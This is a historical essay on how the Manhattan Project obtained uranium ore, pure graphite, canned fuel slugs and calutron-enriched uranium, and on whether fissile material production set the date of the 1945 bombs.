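# Fissile material production and the schedule of the Manhattan Project

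## What a bomb required and how to tell what held it up

The Manhattan Project was the United States' programme, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It ran under Army command from 1942 and exploded three bombs in the summer of 1945: one in a test in New Mexico on 16 July, one over Hiroshima on 6 August and one over Nagasaki on 9 August. Most of the money and workers went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, although popular accounts dwell on the physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. Very large plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford made fissile material, which can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. The project made two kinds, uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

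The usual view is that these plants set the date. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the plants' output from declassified graphs and argues that this output "determined the scheduling of the bombings". Judging that claim requires knowing what a bomb needed and what it means for one of those needs to delay the rest.

### Fission, plutonium and critical mass

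In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, split uranium nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy the split released, and Frisch named it fission. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows with each round of this chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between a single fission and a useful explosion at more than 20 orders of magnitude, which takes about 67 doublings to cover.

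Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, makes up 99.3% of it, and uranium-235, with 143, makes up 0.7%. By March 1940, John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier at Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. But a bomb has to run on fast neutrons, because a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Uranium-238 cannot keep a fast reaction going, so a uranium bomb depended on uranium-235.

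When a nucleus of the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in February 1941 and by May had found it 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Making it in quantity requires a reactor (then called a "pile"), which sustains a controlled chain reaction. The American production reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons. Some of the slowed neutrons split uranium-235 and kept the reaction going, while uranium-238 absorbed others and became plutonium. After a few months, operators removed the uranium and extracted the plutonium chemically.

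Neither material explodes in small amounts, because too many neutrons escape through the surface without splitting a nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. Compressing the metal lowers it, since a neutron then meets more nuclei on its way out. A bomb must hold its core, the fissile part, below that threshold and then bring it well above very quickly, or the reaction starts early and the bomb fizzles.

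Los Alamos found two ways to do this. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another. An implosion bomb compresses its core with surrounding explosives. The gun was much easier to design, but plutonium gives off stray neutrons that would start the reaction before the pieces had come together. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that this ruled out the gun for plutonium.

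### Why enrichment took so much work

Chemistry depends on an atom's electrons, and every uranium atom has 92 of them, so ordinary reactions can't separate the isotopes. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes one exception, a later French process that used a very slight difference in how the isotopes behave in oxidation and reduction, but it never got past a pilot plant. Wartime engineers could use only the difference in mass, which is about 1.3%. They could bend a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic field, pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier, or let a uranium liquid drift between a hot wall and a cold one. In each case the lighter isotope moved slightly differently from the heavier one. A single pass through a barrier achieves very little, so a barrier plant needs a cascade of many enrichment stages, each feeding the next.

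Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 above the 0.7% found in nature. Highly enriched uranium contains a large share of uranium-235, about 80% in the Hiroshima bomb. The standard measure of enrichment effort is separative work, which depends on how much uranium a plant processes, how far it enriches the product and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the remaining uranium, known as tails. To some extent, a plant can use less natural uranium by doing more separative work, or the reverse. In one of the World Nuclear Association's examples for modern reactor fuel, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes either 7.9 units of separative work and 10.4 kg of natural uranium, or 8.9 units and 9.4 kg.

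Most of the work of enriching uranium to 80% or 90% comes in the early stages, when a plant has to process nearly all the unwanted uranium-238. A tonne of natural uranium yields only 120–130 kg of reactor fuel, so the later stages handle much less material. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), from the American nuclear-security organisation NTI, puts the effort of reaching 5% at 70% of what weapons-grade material needs. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives a much lower figure, one third of the work to reach 3%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because together they would mean that going from 3% to 5% takes more work than going from 0.7% to 3%, on far less uranium. NTI's figure looks sounder. On either figure, a plant capable of only slight enrichment could still substantially reduce the work left for the plants that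 completed the enrichment.

### From the Einstein letter to three plants at once

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Progress stayed slow, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official history. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences review panel could say only that a bomb would not come before 1945, and the panel was still thinking in terms of slow neutrons.

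The push came from Britain. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, received a draft of the MAUD report, in which a British committee argued that purified uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Briggs had also received the report but, by Ord's account, filed it without showing it to his scientists, and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. Ord counts the period from late 1939 to September 1942 as one of minor commitment, with about $15 million spent; the next three years cost more than a hundred times as much.

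By the spring of 1942 four methods of producing fissile material were competing: gaseous diffusion through a porous barrier, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium-producing reactor. On 23 May the scientists in charge could not tell which was best and recommended pursuing all four. The Army joined that summer to build the plants, and in September it put Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project. In November he and the project's committees dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without pilot plants. Gosling says this broke with all manufacturing practice and led to repeated shutdowns and troubleshooting once the plants began trial runs.

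On 1 December 1942 Groves instructed the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction for plutonium production, a day before Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction and showed that a reactor could work. In a last review, the reviewers doubted that the electromagnetic method could make enough uranium to matter. James Conant, Bush's deputy, defended it as the only process that might, with luck, deliver enough for a bomb in 1944, since a diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running. The two sides compromised, and Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. Bush had told him that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 and unlikely sooner. The New Mexico test took place sixteen days after that period ended.

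Groves later told Stimson that the project built three major plants at the same time because the planners had expected serious difficulties to force them to abandon at least one method, and they did not know which. Every method survived, and none did well enough for the project to drop the others safely. A large part of the money was therefore spent to protect against the failure of any one method.

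### What the money bought

Ord, using the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, attributes 60% of the costs to Oak Ridge, 20% to Hanford, 4% to Los Alamos and another 4% to research and development elsewhere. Other writers say that "over 80%" or "over 90%" of the money went on production. The figures differ only because they include different costs. The table gives the underlying sums to the end of 1945, from Wellerstein's (2013) *The price of the Manhattan Project*, beside the shares with and without the cost of preparing bombers and crews.

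| Item | $ million | Share without Air Force costs | Share with Air Force costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 60% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 1% |
| Air Force | 76 | not counted | 4% |

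Oak Ridge and Hanford together account for 83.5% of the total excluding the Air Force, hence "over 80%". "Special operating materials" were mostly uranium, but also included refined graphite, fluorine and other materials. Including these and the heavy water plants, which also served production, raises the share to 90.4%.

The Air Force figure of $76 million is uncertain, though the conclusions here don't depend on it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also gives this figure, on a page whose headline figures are in 1996 dollars, and a comment under Wellerstein's article states that the $76 million is too. If so, the wartime amount was about $7 million, the Air Force share falls below half of one per cent, and the column that excludes the Air Force is the better guide.

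The workforce was distributed in a similar way. Contractors' employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to the project's personnel report, reproduced in Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* That figure covers only one month's payroll. Construction at Hanford lost an average of a fifth of its workers every month, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project at some point by August 1945. In April 1945, with Hanford built and Oak Ridge still growing, Groves counted about 79,000 builders and operators at Oak Ridge, about 6,500 operators at Hanford and 6,100 people at Los Alamos.

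### Cost, delay and the critical path

None of this proves that production caused the delay. The heavy water plants cost $27 million and made a substitute for graphite in case graphite failed. Graphite worked, and the project made no large-scale use of the heavy water during the war, so getting all of it a year earlier would not have made a bomb ready any sooner.

Inexpensive parts of a project can delay it as much as expensive ones. In April 1945 Groves reported that there was no longer any hope of an implosion bomb by late spring, because of "scientific difficulties" that Los Alamos, which took 4% of the money, had not yet solved. Ord separates work that needs insight, where a few gifted people can make sudden progress, from "grind", which advances steadily with money and labour, and points out that prices understate the first kind. Scientists' pay was a small expense, but first-rate scientists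 were so scarce that no country could have added many between 1939 and 1945, whatever it spent.

A better test is to ask of each input: would the bomb have been ready sooner had this arrived sooner? An input that passes is a binding constraint. The idea goes with that of the critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the finishing date. Suppose the material is ready at time *M*, the design at time *D*, and final assembly and delivery take a further time *A*. The bomb is then ready at

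max(*M*, *D*) + *A*.

If *M* is later than *D*, material holds up the bomb, and speeding up production helps until *M* is as early as *D*. After that, the design holds it up, and further effort on the plants gains nothing. If *M* and *D* are the same, neither passes the test alone, and only speeding up both would help. The formula also treats the two as independent, but they were not entirely so. Groves told Stimson that the trouble with implosion meant each bomb would need more material, so a design problem could lengthen the wait for the plants.

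The test has to be applied to a particular bomb, since different things delayed the uranium and plutonium weapons. It also needs a starting point. From the end of 1942, the plants may well have taken longest, but an earlier decision to build them would also have passed the test, and the American programme took three years to reach that decision.

Material appears to have held up the uranium bomb. In Wellerstein's table, Oak Ridge's shipments reached 41% of one Hiroshima bomb's worth in early March 1945, 70% in late May and 100% only on 17 July, less than three weeks before the bomb fell. Groves had predicted in an April memorandum that the bomb would be ready about 1 August. The cause of delay is harder to identify for the plutonium bomb. In the same memorandum, Groves expected enough plutonium for a test in early July, but the design that was to use it still did not work as hoped, so *M*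 and *D* were close together.

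## From Congo ore to finished reactor fuel

Uranium-235 and plutonium both come from natural uranium. The project had to find the ore and refine it. For the reactors, it also had to turn the uranium into pure metal and seal that metal in aluminium. A delay at any step would have pushed back *M*, the date when a bomb's material was ready.

### Ore that nobody wanted

Before the war, mining companies dug uranium ore mostly for its radium and sold the uranium as a colouring for glass and ceramics. The Belgian company Union Minière owned the richest known deposit, at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. At most mines, ore with 0.03% uranium oxide was considered good. Shinkolobwe's best ore contained 65% or more, and even the rock that the company rejected as too poor contained up to 20%. By 1937 the company had thirty years' supply in stock, so it closed the mine, which later flooded.

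In May 1939, the British scientist Henry Tizard warned Edgar Sengier, who ran Union Minière, that the ore could mean catastrophe for both their countries if an enemy got hold of it. Sengier moved to New York that September, but some 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds were still in Belgium when the German army arrived in May 1940. Fearing that Germany would take the Congo too, he had 1,139 tonnes of ore sent from there to New York, where it arrived in November and December 1940.

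The ore sat in a warehouse on Staten Island for almost two years. In March 1942 Sengier met State Department officials, who knew nothing of the bomb project and were interested only in cobalt. In July the committee that then ran the American work saw no immediate need for more than the 54 tonnes of oxide it had ordered from Canada. A month later the committee learned that a dealer was trying to buy some of Sengier's ore and send it to the Canadian refinery, so the oxide it was paying to have mined near the Arctic Circle might be coming from Staten Island.

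On 18 September 1942 Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols visited Sengier in New York and wrote out an eight-sentence agreement on a yellow legal pad. The Army bought the Staten Island ore and got first claim on another 2,700 tonnes in the Congo. Union Minière's trading company kept the radium, as it often did in its government contracts, according to the Department of Energy.

Alvin Weinberg, who worked on the design of the Hanford reactors, recalls in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start Up* that he and Eugene Wigner had only 200 tons of uranium to work with in the spring of 1942, which limited their reactor to 1,500 fuel tubes. If the Staten Island ore averaged 65% oxide, it contained about 630 tonnes of uranium, so enough for three such reactors was already in New York. The physicists' mistaken assumption of scarcity did not delay Hanford, because DuPont had much more uranium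 when it took over and built the reactors with 2,004 tubes.

From October 1942 ships brought more ore from the Congo, at about 410 tonnes a month between December and the following May. Two shipments, totalling about 180 tonnes, were lost, one to a U-boat and the other to an accident at sea. Ore still arrived faster than the refineries could process it, and the Army had to store the surplus, so from 1943 onwards earlier deliveries would only have meant longer storage.

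Groves began trying to get the mine reopened in the autumn of 1943. Sengier said it would take 18 to 20 months to pump out the water, bring in power and equipment, and find workers, and the parties did not sign a contract until 25 September 1944. On that timetable, the new ore would arrive in the spring of 1946. Deliveries did rise sharply then, from 770 tonnes of oxide between Japan's surrender and the end of March to 1,786 tonnes in the next three months. The Congo uranium in the bombs of 1945 must therefore have come almost entirely from ore dug by 1937.

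### The other sources, and what luck was worth

The Canadian ore came from the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake, which is free of ice only from early July to early October. The mine had closed in 1940 and reopened in 1942 with flooded workings and rotten timbers, and it kept missing its monthly targets. The Eldorado company also owned the only uranium refinery in North America, at Port Hope in Ontario. In Colorado the Army bought vanadium mining waste, which held about 0.25% uranium oxide, and needed about 344,000 tonnes of it to get 1,224 tonnes of oxide.

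| Source | Oxide in the ore | Oxide obtained by the end of 1946 (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 65% in the richest ore | 6,335 | 68.3% |
| Colorado Plateau | 0.25% | 1,224 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 1% | 1,031 | 11.1% |
| Captured in Europe | – | 436 | 4.7% |
| Bought from American stocks | – | 245 | 2.6% |
| Total | | 9,271 | |

These totals include a good deal of uranium that came too late for the war. In June 1944 the United States, Britain and Canada set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium abroad and keep others from getting it. The Trust bought 1,560 tonnes from the Congo that year and later contracted for all of Shinkolobwe's output until 1956. These purchases contributed almost nothing to the bombs of 1945 but were very important to the postwar arsenal.

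Sengier's early shipment probably saved less time than its fame suggests. It weighed less than three months' worth of the shipments that followed the Army's deal, although some of the later ore was lower grade. It was most useful in the last months of 1942, when little other ore had arrived.

The stock still in the Congo would have been much harder to replace. In 1942 the project aimed for about 1,500 tonnes of oxide by mid-1944, but Canada and Colorado together had supplied little more than that by the end of 1946. If the fuel load grew in proportion to the number of tubes, filling three Hanford reactors once took about 730 tonnes of metal, or 860 tonnes of oxide before losses. Without Shinkolobwe, the project might barely have filled them, probably late and with little left over for the enrichment plants. The project therefore owed a lot to the radium trade, which had mined far more ore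 than it could sell.

Ore alone was not enough. Germany captured a larger stock in Belgium than Sengier had sent to New York, and more than 1,000 tonnes of refined uranium went from there to Germany, but the Germans never got a reactor to work.

### Why a few atoms of boron matter

Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and a reactor keeps going only if *k* is at least 1. In a reactor made of natural uranium and graphite, *k* can only just reach 1, because uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons and others escape. Any impurity that absorbs a few more can stop the reaction.

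Boron is especially harmful. According to values in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024), a boron atom is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to absorb a slow neutron. Five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms would double the number of neutrons lost in the graphite.

The uranium had to be just as pure. Rare earth elements such as gadolinium also absorb neutrons strongly, and removing the last impurities at Port Hope proved too slow and expensive. The refinery instead produced oxide that was 97% pure, which Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St Louis, purified further. By July 1942 Mallinckrodt was making a ton of highly pure oxide a day. Port Hope's capacity rose from 27 tonnes a month before the war to 140. By December 1943 a new refinery at Tonawanda, New York, was running at 110% of its planned 47 tonnes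 a month.

Turning the oxide into metal was harder at first. Frank Spedding's group at Iowa State College developed a better process, which became available in 1943. Metal was short in 1942, but Hanford did not need its first full load until September 1944, and by then the suppliers had caught up.

### Graphite from the right oil field

Leo Szilard, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, started asking manufacturers for their purest graphite in July 1939. He wanted four short tons, more than any American customer had ever ordered. Even the better grades contained too much boron, which nobody could measure reliably at the time. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and tested how strongly the ash absorbed neutrons. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, the largest manufacturer, had measured the boron in the same graphite, but the ash absorbed less than half as much as his figure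 implied.

Szilard guessed that most of the boron had escaped with the fumes, but MacPherson did not believe it. When Szilard kept pressing for boron-free graphite, National Carbon replied that the research would take more time than the company wanted to spend. That February Szilard wrote that beryllium or heavy water looked more promising.

Manufacturers make graphite by baking coke, a residue of oil or coal, in very hot furnaces. The heat drives off many impurities but leaves the boron, so the project needed coke with less boron to start with. In the winter of 1941–42, project physicists Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison visited the Speer Carbon Company in Pennsylvania. Speer had found that coke from the nearby Kendall Oil Company made better electrodes, and this coke also happened to contain very little boron. The physicists got Speer to leave out other ingredients that brought in impurities,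 although this halved the yield. In May 1942 Fermi tested the graphite and got a *k* of 0.995.

Speer was too small to make the 250 tons of graphite needed for a full-scale experiment by the end of the year. Hilberry offered National Carbon the highest priority in the war economy, and within a week the War Production Board had taken over the company's capacity. National Carbon used the Kendall coke, ran its furnaces hotter and for longer, and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The table gives the absorption of each graphite in millibarns, a measure of how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron. The second column corrects the wartime results with modern data.

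| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer, with Kendall coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, reactor grade | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 4.9 (American), 7.5 (German) | 3.2 |

Kendall's coke accounts for 1.0 millibarn of the 1.4-millibarn difference in neutron absorption cross section between National Carbon's ordinary and reactor-grade graphite, and the hotter furnaces account for the other 0.4. The physicists were lucky to find the coke, but they found it only because they were looking for purer graphite.

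The wait for graphite delayed the first chain reaction. The last shipment reached Chicago on 2 December 1942, and Fermi added it to the reactor and started the reactor the same day. It is less clear that the wait delayed the bomb. If Szilard had got his clean graphite in early 1941, a working reactor might have persuaded the government to commit sooner. But a British report about uranium-235 was what persuaded the government, and Groves told DuPont to start on the plutonium plants the day before Fermi's reactor ran. After that, graphite was no longer a problem. In 1944 builders stacked the graphite for the first Hanford reactor and put on its top shield in about a month.

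### The German measurement

German physicists tested graphite at almost the same time and gave it up. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg built a sphere of Siemens graphite, the purest that German industry made in bulk, and measured how far neutrons travelled in it before being absorbed. This gave an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that impurities in the ash explained only 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. The physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could not work if the cross-section was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium.

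Bothe's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite fits the amount of boron that Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found in the graphite a few months later. The result was about a fifth too high because Bothe used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. Germany's failure to build a reactor is usually blamed on a mistake by Bothe. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, said in 1967 that air between the bricks had spoiled the experiment, but simulations by Park and colleagues showed that even 1% of air would have raised the result to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe measured.

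So Bothe's measurement was roughly right for the Siemens graphite, but his value for pure carbon was badly wrong. Most of the boron had escaped when he burned his sample, as it had from Fermi's about two weeks before, and he had no colleague like Szilard to suspect it. The error mattered because a figure of 7.5 for pure carbon implied that cleaner graphite would hardly help.

The German Army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but its report still ruled out graphite because it considered making purer carbon "practically impossible". Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable decision. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, its steelworks were desperate for coke of any kind, and nobody had yet invented a way to remove boron with chlorine gas. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his firm could have supplied a small amount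 of purer graphite in 1940. That might have been enough to correct Bothe's figure for carbon, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The shortage of good coke seems to be the more important reason Germany gave up on graphite, though Bothe's mistaken measurement made it easier to stop looking for a purer supply.

### The slugs

Water from the Columbia River cooled the Hanford reactors, and uranium reacts with water. Every slug, a short cylinder of uranium, therefore needed a sealed aluminium jacket. If a jacket leaked, the uranium could swell and jam the slug in its tube. Gosling explains that the reactor would be too radioactive for anyone to repair many of its parts. Heat also had to pass easily from the uranium into the water, so the engineers wanted to bond each slug to its jacket with a layer of metal.

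Hardly anyone had worked with more than a few grams of uranium. DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945) describes how the company had to learn to shape hundreds of tons of it while the research continued. Shavings caught fire, and small amounts of water made the fires worse.

The first large batch of slugs was for the Clinton reactor at Oak Ridge, which was smaller and did not need the bond. The aluminium company Alcoa was supposed to deliver 90,000 by the end of August 1943 but did not start sealing them until 14 June. Alcoa thought about 97% of its welds were tight, but a stricter test showed that about half leaked, and the company changed to a different kind of welding. It eventually sealed about 120,000 slugs for $124,000, or roughly a dollar each, not counting the uranium.

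The Hanford slugs were harder to make because of the bond. DuPont's main method used an aluminium-silicon alloy, and in mid-April 1944 fewer than 20% of the slugs made this way passed inspection. By late April the figure was about 25%, and DuPont did not expect better technique alone to raise it much. Rejected slugs also tied up uranium, so the company had to find a way to recover it. DuPont calculated that no method would produce 50,000 good slugs for the first reactor by 1 July.

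DuPont could have met that date by lowering its standards for the slugs. The standards rested "almost entirely on theory and calculation", as DuPont admitted, because nobody had yet run a reactor of this kind. Some of the rejected slugs may have been usable, but a bad one could put a tube out of action, so DuPont looked for other solutions. The Chicago laboratory recommended a production line for slugs bonded with zinc. On 2 May DuPont's plutonium division asked for 48,000 unbonded slugs, made in outside factories so that work at Hanford could continue undisturbed.

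The workers at Hanford got the original method working in time. In Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection, one participant remembers his team trying it by hand with tongs. They burned a hole through the first tube, tried again and had slugs that looked good by the end of the evening. By late July the workers had overcome the main difficulties, and DuPont cancelled the unbonded slugs after its suppliers had made about 37,000.

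The first reactor was not yet ready for the slugs. Work on it had begun in February, and according to the Nuclear Museum, the wiring and piping took until about the middle of August. Fermi loaded the first slug on 13 September, about seven weeks after the slug problem was under control. Crews may have spent some of the four weeks after the piping was finished waiting for slugs, but they also had final checks to make. The slug problem threatened to delay Hanford but probably caused no delay, or at most a few weeks.

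If the bond had kept failing into the autumn, DuPont could have filled about three-quarters of the first reactor with unbonded slugs. These slugs would have transferred heat less well, so the operators would probably have had to run the reactor at lower power and wait longer for the plutonium. On 18 August, DuPont was still worried enough to order equipment to make both unbonded and zinc-bonded slugs at Hanford.

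## Y-12: separating uranium with magnets

The uranium bomb, unlike Hanford's reactors, needed enriched uranium. Virtually all the uranium-235 that reached Los Alamos during the war had passed through one Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, which separated the isotopes with magnets. Physicists had long used this method in the laboratory, and Y-12 was the first of the project's enrichment plants to start up. Making enough uranium-235 for one bomb still took about a year and a half.

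### How a calutron works

In November 1941 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence took apart one of his cyclotrons, the particle accelerators he had invented, and built a separator around its magnet. He named the machine the calutron, after California University and the cyclotron.

Pumps remove nearly all the air from the calutron's tank. A heater vaporises a uranium salt, and an electric arc knocks electrons off the vapour, leaving positively charged ions. A high voltage pulls the ions through a slit to form a beam, and the magnet bends the beam into a semicircle. If an ion has mass *m* and charge *q*, the voltage is *V* and the strength of the magnetic field is *B*, the radius of its path is

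*r* = (1/*B*) × √(2*mV*/*q*).

Uranium-238 is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its path is about 0.6% wider. The two streams arrive at slightly different places, where separate pockets catch them.

The difficulty was producing enough uranium-235. A one-ampere beam delivers about 213 grams of uranium a day, of which only 1.5 grams are uranium-235. Lawrence's first beam, on 2 December 1941, was five millionths of an ampere and would have taken more than 300,000 years to deliver a kilogram of uranium-235.

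Most physicists doubted that anyone could make the beam much stronger, because positive ions repel each other and a strong beam should spread until the isotopes overlap. At this theoretical limit, a thousand machines would have needed more than five years to collect a kilogram. But Lawrence had seen the beam from his cyclotron hold together, and according to Berkeley Lab's *The Calutron*, he guessed that negative particles formed in the air were responsible. He was right. The ions knock electrons off the gas left in the tank, and these electrons collect in the beam and cancel its charge.

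A group at Cornell University had seen the same effect with lithium that summer. *Calutron Revisited* (Ivey, 2005) points out that cathode-ray tubes already used gas to focus their beams in the 1920s. German and Japanese scientists nevertheless gave up on magnetic separation because they thought the problem could not be solved. A good beam at Y-12 eventually carried about 400 times the supposed limit.

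That was still very little uranium. Gosling describes an early plan to separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day with 2,000 ion sources and collectors, or 0.05 grams per source. Lawrence tried to reduce the number of tanks needed by putting several beams in each, but the beams had to cross and at first disturbed one another. His team eventually got two beams, and later four, to work in one tank.

### Why Y-12 needed two stages

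The gas that held the beam together also made the product less pure. Some uranium-238 ions hit gas molecules, lost energy and turned more sharply, which took them into the uranium-235 pocket. Uranium-238 is so much more common that even a small share of stray ions mattered, but pumping out more of the gas made the beam unstable. One pass produced uranium with about 15% uranium-235, far short of what a bomb needed.

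In March 1943, a month after construction started, Groves approved a second stage. The Alpha calutrons would enrich natural uranium to about 15%, and the Beta calutrons would take the Alpha product to bomb grade. Even with no losses, a kilogram of 15% uranium requires about 21 kg of natural uranium, so the Beta stage had much less material to process. Its tanks were about half the size of the Alpha tanks, and the plant needed fewer of them.

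The first assemblies of tanks and magnets were called racetracks because they were arranged in a large oval, with tanks and magnets alternating. Later ones were straight but kept the name. An Alpha racetrack held 96 tanks and a Beta racetrack 36. The Department of Energy counts nine Alpha racetracks (864 tanks) and eight Beta racetracks (288 tanks), although two of the Beta racetracks came into use only after the war.

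### Silver, power and people

In January 1943, while the tank design was still changing, Groves told the contractors to have the first racetrack running by 1 July and 500 tanks delivered by the end of the year. Stone & Webster, the Boston engineering firm in charge of construction, broke ground on 18 February, and soon its draughtsmen could not produce blueprints fast enough for the builders.

Popp and colleagues put the construction workforce at 10,000 by September and 20,000 at its peak, and the firm interviewed some 400,000 people to fill the jobs. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), Groves recalls a first construction estimate of $12–17 million for a much smaller plant. By the end of 1946, construction had cost $304 million.

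The magnets needed thousands of tons of copper, which the war had made scarce. Silver could replace it because it conducts electricity at least as well, and the Treasury had plenty. In August 1942 Nichols, the Army officer who would soon buy Sengier's ore, asked a Treasury official for 6,000 tons of silver, and the official replied that the Treasury always measured silver in troy ounces.

Published figures for the silver the Army eventually borrowed range from "over 12,000" tons to 15,000. The best figure is 14,700 short tons (13,300 tonnes), which both Berkeley Lab and Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* give. Gosling's "almost 15,000" looks like the same number rounded. In *Bullion to B-fields*, Reed used the project's documents and found that the Treasury released over 14,000 tons between October 1942 and September 1944. Inside Science reports his estimate that all the silver would make a cube 35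 feet on a side. A silver cube that size would weigh about 14,000 short tons.

The low figure of "over 12,000 US tons" comes from Popp and colleagues, which is odd because Reed is one of the three authors. Some accounts put the loan at 395 million troy ounces, which is 13,500 US tons or 12,300 metric tons, so the authors may have labelled a metric figure as US tons.

Y-12 values the silver at $600 million, about twice what the plant cost to build. Nearly all of it went back to the Treasury after the war, and the last 67 tons followed in 1970. Because of the loan, copper did not delay the plant. Shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators were a greater threat to Groves's schedule.

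Between November 1943 and the end of September 1945 the plant used 1.85 billion kWh of electricity, which cost nearly $8 million. Popp and colleagues put the share of US power generation used by Oak Ridge as a whole at close to 1%, which is much more plausible than Gosling's figure of one-seventh by the end of the war. Gosling's figure can't be right, because it would mean about 39 billion kWh a year, some twenty times what Y-12 used in almost two years.

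Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, ran the plant and eventually employed 4,800 tank operators. Most were young women from the area, often straight out of high school, and the company did not tell them what the machines were for. They adjusted dials at control panels to keep the beams steady. Scientists from Berkeley had operated the first machines, and Nichols found that the women were producing more. He and Lawrence arranged a contest, which the scientists lost. Nichols thought the scientists wasted time looking for the cause of every small fluctuation.

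### Rust, leaks and lost uranium

When testing began in the autumn of 1943, faults stopped the first racetrack. Theory could predict the path of an ion very well, but it was little help with these problems. Tanks leaked air, welds failed, electrical circuits broke down, and operators made mistakes. The magnets were so strong that they pulled the 14-ton tanks up to three inches out of line, and workers had to fasten the tanks down more securely.

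The worst fault was in the magnet coils, which kept short-circuiting. Groves arrived on 15 December, shut the racetrack down and had a magnet broken open. It contained handfuls of rust. Rust and dirt had got into the oil that cooled the coils, and the manufacturer had also wound them too tightly. The coils went back to the factory in Milwaukee for cleaning and rewinding, and the racetrack did not run again until March.

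The second Alpha racetrack started in mid-January 1944. All its tanks worked at least briefly, but repair crews could not keep up with the electrical failures. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium at 12% uranium-235, or 24 grams of the isotope. Under the early plan, a racetrack with 192 beams would have collected nearly ten grams of uranium-235 a day, or more than 400 grams in the same six weeks, about twenty times the actual output.

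The first Beta racetrack began running on 11 March. It separated the isotopes so badly that its ion sources needed a complete redesign. Y-12 sent its first bomb-grade uranium to Los Alamos on 7 June. The newer Alpha II racetracks, which had four beams in each tank, began coming into use in July, but their insulators kept failing for months until the project found better porcelain.

A calutron also wasted most of its feed, which coated the inside of the tank instead of reaching the collectors. Berkeley Lab says that just 4 or 5% of the uranium-235 in the feed ended up in the output. This was tolerable at the Alpha stage, where the feed was natural uranium. But the Beta feed had already been enriched in the Alpha machines, so losing it wasted that enrichment too.

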